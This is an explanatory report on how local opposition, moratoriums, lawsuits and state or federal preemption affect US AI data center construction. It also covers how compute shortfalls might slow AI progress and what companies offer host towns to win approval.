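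### Could there be more chips than places to put them?

How much computing capacity AI gains in a year depends on whichever is scarcer, chips or powered buildings. Suppose the US opens 38 GW of data centers in 2027, enough for about 9.7 million Vera Rubin accelerators. If manufacturers deliver only 9 million, about 3 GW of data centers will stand empty, so opponents could delay 2.3 GW without reducing capacity. If manufacturers deliver 11 million, 1.3 million will have no data center to run in even without delays, and each delayed gigawatt will leave another 256,000 unused.

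Commentators disagree about which of these is more likely. Chris Bryant of Bloomberg has warned of too many chips and too few usable sites. Asa Fitch wrote in The Wall Street Journal that delays were already "biting", and found it curious that chipmakers had not warned about them. He suggested that chipmakers may not be able to tell how much construction is really going on. By contrast, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processor chips could replace data centers and power as the main constraint in 2027 and 2028.

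SemiAnalysis's November revision supports the second view. The firm cut its estimate of the power Nvidia's chips will draw, by 14% for 2027 and 35% for 2028. Those cuts are larger than the 12% of capacity it expects to arrive late, so buildings look less scarce in its forecasts than they did in October. EconoTimes reports that financing and AI companies' revenue were bigger reasons for the cuts than a lack of buildings.

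However, there can be local shortages even when the country has enough data center space overall. A hyperscaler whose campus is delayed can't use an empty hall in another state if the hall belongs to a competitor, lacks the right cooling or is too small. Some chips can therefore sit in warehouses while buildings stand empty. The companies most at risk are those that rely on a few very large sites or on inexperienced developers.

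Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned data center capacity may open in the near term, according to The Week. The Week reports the estimate alongside shortages of workers, gas turbines and grid connections, so it does not measure how much capacity local opposition prevents. The seriousness of the shortfall also depends on which projects Goldman counted as planned. Half of the 385 GW pipeline would be over 190 GW, nearly twice what SemiAnalysis expects for 2027 and 2028 combined. If Goldman counted only a shorter list of projects with firm opening dates, the shortfall would be serious.

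### How much would less compute slow AI?

AI progress would slow by less than the share of compute lost, because companies also make progress by finding better methods. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better methods have contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

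Anthropic's figures show that training a single model can take only a small share of a large site's capacity. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A 1 GW site with the computing power of 2.1 million H100s, running at 40% of its peak, would finish 10²⁶ calculations in about 33 hours.

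backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the largest ones may have used more. Even a model that used ten times as much would need the site for only two weeks. A delayed campus is therefore unlikely to stop a company from training its next model, but the company would have less compute for serving customers and running research experiments.

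**Serving customers.** Patel estimates that the cost of an AI answer of a given quality falls about sixtyfold a year, and that useful work per watt rises about fortyfold. At the fortyfold rate, efficiency gains would offset a 10% power shortage in about ten days. This applies only to tasks that AI can already do, and part of the gain comes from installing newer chips, which also need data center space. Patel expects the shortage to continue despite these gains because customers keep moving on to harder tasks that use more compute. A delay would probably raise prices and tighten limits for users.

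**Research.** Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes a simple model of this by Ryan Greenblatt:

**Software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45**

If compute falls by 10% and labor stays the same, progress slows by 5%. But AI now does part of the labor and runs on the same chips, so a shortage could reduce labor too. If labor also fell by 10%, progress would slow by 10%. The real effect should be between 5% and 10%.

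| Research compute below plan | Progress slows by, if labor is unaffected | Progress slows by, if labor falls equally |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 27% | 50% |

The 5.8 GW that SemiAnalysis expects to be late is about 5% of the 121 GW of new US capacity due by the end of 2028. If AI companies cut their research compute by the same share, a year's progress would take between one and three weeks longer. In the upper-limit case for Texas, where 10% of the new capacity is missing, the delay would be between two and a half and six weeks. These numbers are rough because the exponents are one researcher's estimates and a company could protect its research by serving fewer customers.

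Methods and compute are also harder to separate than Kaplan's claim might suggest. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of all AI progress to algorithmic progress, but lists compute for experiments as one of the things that produce algorithmic progress. Tadepalli argues that growth in research compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and he therefore thinks limits on research compute would be an effective form of regulation.

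Some better methods also give most of their benefit only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A company without enough compute for the larger run would miss most of the benefit and might not notice that the technique was useful.

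AI progress has sped up so far despite the compute shortage. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a November report by the AI evaluation organization METR. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The refusals and moratoriums of 2026 had not visibly slowed Anthropic, though it might have progressed even faster with more compute.

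University researchers and small AI companies can't pay emergency prices, so they would probably feel a shortage sooner than the leading labs. Among those labs, OpenAI may be more vulnerable because it depends unusually heavily on sites that residents have fought. It is the intended user of both Project Jupiter and the Saline campus, which together should draw about 3.8 GW, enough to power nearly a million Vera Rubin accelerators.

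## What do companies and governments do to get projects approved, and at what price?

A company can afford to spend many millions of dollars to avoid a year's delay if that delay could cost it billions. Companies have promised to pay for power plants, given money and land to local governments, redesigned buildings, arranged backup sites and gone to court. Most of these measures cost little compared with a $47 billion campus, but there is much less evidence that they win residents over.

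### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Electricity prices are residents' most common complaint, so the largest companies have promised to pay for the power they need. The five largest hyperscalers, along with OpenAI and xAI, signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on March 4, 2026. They committed to build, buy or fund enough new power generation to meet their data centers' demand, and to pay for the grid upgrades needed to connect them, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. The Dallas Express reports that they also agreed to negotiate separate electricity rates with utilities and state governments.

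In July, 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives, 28 data center developers and 23 Republican governors also signed the pledge, according to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*. The developers' signatures matter because developers, rather than the original signatories, often apply for a building's grid connection.

The pledge is voluntary, and a resident whose bill rises can't enforce it. State regulators still decide how a utility divides its costs among customers. Some signatories also promised little new. Indiana Michigan Power described signing as "reaffirming the approach it is already taking", in the White House's *What They Are Saying* (2026). A House committee unanimously passed a similar bill that week, Missoula Current reported, but the full House and the Senate still had to pass it.

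Even a company that keeps its promise to pay for a new power plant may raise other people's electricity bills until the plant opens. If its data center opens in 2027 and the plant opens in 2030, the data center will compete with other customers for electricity from existing plants for three years.

The pledge has not visibly reduced opposition. Local governments adopted moratoriums at a record rate three months after the companies signed it, and opponents won 40 of the 41 local votes in November. The pledge does nothing about noise, water or the loss of farmland, though the backlash might have been worse without it.

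### What does on-site power add to the cost?

A company can keep its promise by building a power plant at the data center. At the signing, SpaceX president Gwynne Shotwell committed xAI to developing 1.2 GW of power as the main source for its supercomputer near Memphis, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026).

If a gas plant costs $2.5 million per MW, a plant for a 1 GW campus would cost $2.5 billion, adding about 5% to Foxconn's $47 billion estimate for the whole site. A campus without a grid connection would spend more, because it would need spare generators in case others break down. Project Jupiter plans to use up to 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day. At $4 per dekatherm, that would cost about $580 million a year, or $240 million per GW, compared with the $1.3 billion a year that Foxconn allows for electricity.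 The owner also has to maintain the plant and recover its cost, but on-site power may not be much more expensive than grid power over the life of the campus.

The value of opening sooner depends on the price of compute. By the earlier calculation, a one-year delay before construction costs $3.7 billion if the site would rent for $25 billion a year, but only $0.2 billion if it would rent for $15 billion. A $2.5 billion power plant that lets the site open a year sooner therefore pays for itself immediately at the higher rent, but has to pay for itself through cheaper electricity at the lower one.

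These sums leave out the new objections that a gas plant can provoke. The plant may need an air permit and a pipeline, as Project Jupiter did even after its developers switched from turbines to fuel cells. Building beside an existing power station isn't always easier. Montour County, Pennsylvania, refused to rezone more land for data centers, which Talen Energy wanted as part of a plan to put them near its power plants. Data Center Frontier suggests that such sites may attract more scrutiny.

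### What do companies give host towns?

In Montgomery County, Missouri, Amazon is contributing over $7 million for emergency dispatch services, a building at the fairgrounds and a fund for community projects. Its offers elsewhere have been much smaller. In 2025 it announced a $250,000 community fund alongside a $20 billion plan for Pennsylvania, and in North Carolina it offered $150,000 alongside a $10 billion plan.

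| Place | Community payment | Planned investment | Payment per $1 million invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | $250,000 | $20 billion | $12.50 |
| North Carolina | $150,000 | $10 billion | $15 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | About $14 million | $16 billion | $875 |

The two Amazon figures cover only the grant funds, not the taxes or training programs, so they understate what those places receive, but the gap is still large. Saline Township got about $6,000 per resident, but only after its board had refused the project and the developer had sued. This suggests that a town gets more if it has the power to refuse a project, although one case can't prove it.

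Companies also want assurance that local governments won't block a project after approving it. In October 2026, King George County, Virginia, recognized Amazon's vested right to build a data center campus on the site of a former coal plant, as part of a $6 billion deal (Scott, 2026, *King George reaches data center campus deal with Amazon*). That recognition should help protect the campus from later moratoriums and zoning changes. The county had earlier voted to renegotiate a deal that gave Amazon tax rebates (Data Center Dynamics, *King George County votes to renegotiate Amazon deal*).

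### Can a better design win approval?

Public works can address a complaint more directly than a grant can. Microsoft's water reuse plant in Quincy, Washington, cost $31 million and treats cooling water so that its data centers can use it again. A plant at that price would add about 1.3% to the cost of a $2.3 billion building for a 200 MW project. A developer can also choose a closed cooling system, which recirculates water but often uses more electricity. San Marcos rejected its data center even after the developer offered stricter limits on water use.

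Noise can be harder to fix. *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* (Bousquin, 2026) mentions walls that would have to be 4.5 feet thick to muffle a data center. Surrounding the building with empty land is simpler, and the cost depends on local land prices. A 100-acre buffer would cost $12 million at the top price offered in Wisconsin, or half a percent of the building's cost. The same buffer would cost $350 million at the price Amazon paid in Ashburn, Virginia. Developers can therefore afford buffers much more easily in the country than in a crowded suburb.

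### Why did Amazon give Loudoun County $70 million?

Amazon is giving Loudoun County $5 million in cash for housing and 25 acres of land, where the county plans an arts center and an indoor sports facility. Together these are worth about $70 million, but reports in October 2026 that Amazon paid the county that amount are misleading, because most of it is the estimated value of the land. The same reports mention $427 million, which is what Amazon had paid for the whole campus, and none of that went to the county. Hong reports the terms from a press conference that Phyllis Randall, the county board's chair, held with an Amazon vice president.

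In return, the county will fast-track the rezoning of Amazon's remaining land, mainly for housing. Randall expects the rezoning to take about a year. The new zoning will not allow data centers, even by special exception, according to Potomac Local News.

Amazon had tried to get its four buildings approved by right, Virginia Business reported in August. In 2025, Loudoun had ended by-right approval for most new data centers, so the two sides could have fought over whether this site still qualified. Amazon gave up any legal action to build data centers there, and the deal spared both sides a lengthy court battle, according to *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus* (Alnwick, 2026).

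Amazon therefore paid the $70 million to leave, not to get a project approved. It may have thought this worthwhile because it has many other data centers in Loudoun and will need the supervisors' votes again.

### Spare sites, withdrawals and easier land

A developer can protect itself against a refusal by working on several sites at once and building on whichever is approved first. An option on 200 acres might cost $1.2 million, and surveys and lawyers could bring the total per site to a few million dollars. In Texas, Senate Bill 6 also requires a large electricity customer to pay at least $100,000 for a grid study. Five spare sites at $3 million each would cost $15 million, while a one-year delay to a 1 GW campus that has barely started could cost $1.1 billion.

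Keeping spare sites is probably the best value of all the responses, at least for the developer. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a surplus of early-stage sites and say that hyperscalers are finding ways around blocked ones. But utilities have to sort through the extra connection requests, and every speculative proposal can alarm another town, even one where nobody was going to build. By April 2026, large customers, most of them data centers, had asked to connect more than 410 GW to the Texas grid, nearly five times its record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of the data center demand to be phantom.

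Companies with other sites can also withdraw more easily. Amazon dropped a third campus in Louisa County, Virginia, in July 2025 while it was building two others there (Janney, 2025, *Amazon cancels data center in Louisa County*). In August 2026 it withdrew from Calvert County, Maryland, shortly before officials were due to discuss a six-month moratorium. The landowner, Constellation, said it still saw an opportunity for data centers in the county, News From The States reported.

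Developers also look for land where fewer officials can refuse them. In Texas, cities can zone land but counties generally can't. Nearly half of the data centers planned in the state are in unincorporated areas, compared with 12% of existing ones, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Zoning doesn't explain the whole difference, since cheap land, power and fiber lines also attract developers to these areas. The advantage shrank when the state stopped new data center connections to the grid in August and froze environmental permits in September, because both measures also apply in unincorporated areas.

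### Do developers win in court?

Sometimes, though in the cases below they have mostly won permission or the end of a moratorium rather than money.

| Place | Developer's main argument | Damages sought | Latest reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill County, Texas | The county had no power to adopt a moratorium | $100 million | County repealed it; case dismissed |
| Hood County, Texas | A missed deadline meant automatic approval | – | Developers lost and planned to appeal |
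| Chatham County, North Carolina | A zoning permit had created a vested right | – | Judge exempted the developer |
| Imperial County, California | No emergency justified the moratorium | – | Court found too little evidence of a threat |
| Nashville, Tennessee | The moratorium violated the developer's rights | – | Mostly dismissed |
| Monroe Township, New Jersey | The ban violated equal protection and free speech | $300 million | Pending in federal court |
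| Eagan, Minnesota | The city had no power to adopt a moratorium | $50,000 | Pending |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | The county wrongly denied two applications | $184 million and $160 million | Pending |

**Lack of authority.** The Hill County case ended fastest. RCM Hill, which had contracts to buy more than 800 acres, sued on May 27, and the commissioners unanimously repealed the moratorium eight days later. They replaced it with a checklist for developers, Goldenstein (2026) reported. The checklist covers water use, traffic, noise and economic effects, and requires notice to nearby residents, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). The case was later dismissed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. The county's top official, Shane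 Brassell, still called the moratorium a success because some of the less desirable projects had left.

RCM Hill also argued that the moratorium was a taking: the county had in effect taken its property and owed compensation under the Constitution. According to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026), the company argued that the moratorium removed all economic use of the land, and also asked the court to weigh the financial harm and the investors' reasonable expectations. K&L Gates thinks the county's lack of authority was probably the stronger argument. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that even a 32-month moratorium was not automatically a taking, so a developer facing a one-year pause will struggle to win by arguing that it lost all economic use of its land.

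**Vested rights.** A state judge exempted the Chatham County developer from the one-year moratorium (Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*). The developer had spent more than $11 million on a 750 MW plan, relying on a county permit confirming that the zoning allowed it (WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*). The project was meant for cryptocurrency mining, but an AI developer with a similar permit could make the same argument.

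Developers in Hood County sued for automatic approval of two data center campuses, arguing that officials had failed to act on their plans within 30 days. They lost because the court accepted that their filings were not "development plans" as state law defines them (KTTZ, 2026). The county could then continue its review (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*).

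The Nashville developer, DC BLOX, lost most of its federal case in October (Akers, *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*). In what appears to be the same ruling, the judge found that DC BLOX had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it had, but left it free to sue again (Law360, *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*).

The suits with the largest claims are still undecided. Hexa Builders sued Monroe Township after officials denied its application for a 1-million-square-foot data center (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *A South Jersey town banned data centers*, 2026). The township has asked the court to dismiss the case (McKillop, *New Jersey Data Center Bans Draw a Second Developer Lawsuit*, 2026). The much smaller suit against Eagan challenges the one-year moratorium that the city adopted in February (MPR News, *Lawsuit filed against city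 of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium*, 2026).

In Loudoun, Quantum Park and Ox sued over denials that came before the county adopted a 12-month pause on November 17. Voltgrid News' *Loudoun County Sued for $334M Over Data Center, Substation Denials* (2026) reports claims of $184 million and $160 million, which total $344 million, not the $334 million in its headline, so one of its figures must be wrong. Supervisor Kristen Umstattd warned that paying the claims in full would equal a 20% increase in property tax bills. The companies may win less, or nothing, but claims this large can frighten a local government into settling, as the cost of a long case did in Saline Township.

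Winning a lawsuit doesn't always clear the way to build. In September a judge found that Imperial County had too little evidence of an immediate threat to justify its emergency moratorium (Dodd (2026), *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). But the same month, a judge halted a 330 MW data center there because the county had skipped the project's environmental review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026). The city of Imperial and the Sierra Club had brought that case.

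### Can Washington or a state overrule a town?

States hold most of the power to regulate land use and pass much of it on to cities and counties. Congress can't order a county board to approve a rezoning, because the Supreme Court has held that the federal government may not command state and local officials to carry out its policies. But Congress can override local rules in areas it has the power to regulate, such as interstate commerce. It did this for interstate gas pipelines, and partly for cell towers in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. A town can still refuse a tower, but it must decide within a reasonable time, explain its refusal in writing and avoid shutting out wireless service altogether.

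President Trump has less power to do this alone. In July 2025 he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and make federal land available for them. The order does little for a developer who is building on private land and needs only a council's vote. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that it was unclear by August 2026 whether the federal government would challenge state restrictions, and that voters in both parties dislike data centers.

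States can go further, since local governments get their powers from the state. West Virginia's House Bill 2014, passed in 2025, stops cities and counties from applying their zoning rules to certain large data centers. It also gives the host county only part of the property tax, which weakens one of the main reasons to welcome a project. A state can also overrule a town that wants a data center. South Carolina has considered barring local approvals until the state writes its own rules, according to Napoli Shkolnik's *Data Center Bans & Moratoriums*.

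The main argument for overriding local votes is that a town bears the noise and construction while people across the country use the AI. In a June 2026 Ipsos poll that TechRadar cites, 55% of Americans did not oppose new data centers in general, but 59% would oppose one within 10 miles of home. If every town blocked data centers nearby, the country could end up with fewer of them than most people would accept. A single state decision could also spare developers from facing the same dispute in one county after another.

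Some towns accept data centers, and developers have proposed far more capacity than they will build. A local veto can therefore move projects to places where residents object less, and it lets residents demand quieter buildings or more money. Overriding the veto would give opponents a stronger reason to elect governors who want a pause, as voters in Texas, Ohio and Georgia already have. The case for an override would be stronger if rejected projects usually had nowhere else to go, but nobody has measured how many of them move.

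Rushing a decision can also make it easier to overturn, which is a risk for developers (Arnold & Porter, *Fast Tracked but Not Frictionless*, 2026). After a closed session in June 2025, supervisors in Botetourt County, Virginia, voted 5–0 without discussion to approve an agreement for a Google data center. A neighbor sued on November 2, 2026, arguing that the board had left the agreement off its published agenda. Three weeks later, a judge canceled the approval, stopped construction and ordered a public hearing (All Virginia News, *Judge halts Google data center construction in Botetourt County*, 2026). These mistakes cost local governments money too. Prince William County spent $1.72 million defending its approval of the Digital Gateway before it gave up (WTOP, *Prince William Co. withdraws from Digital Gateway lawsuit, reversing course from 2023*, 2026).

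A milder alternative would be a deadline like the one for cell towers, which would let local officials refuse a data center but not delay the decision indefinitely. The law would have to name data center applications explicitly, or developers could lose a dispute over definitions, as they did in Hood County.
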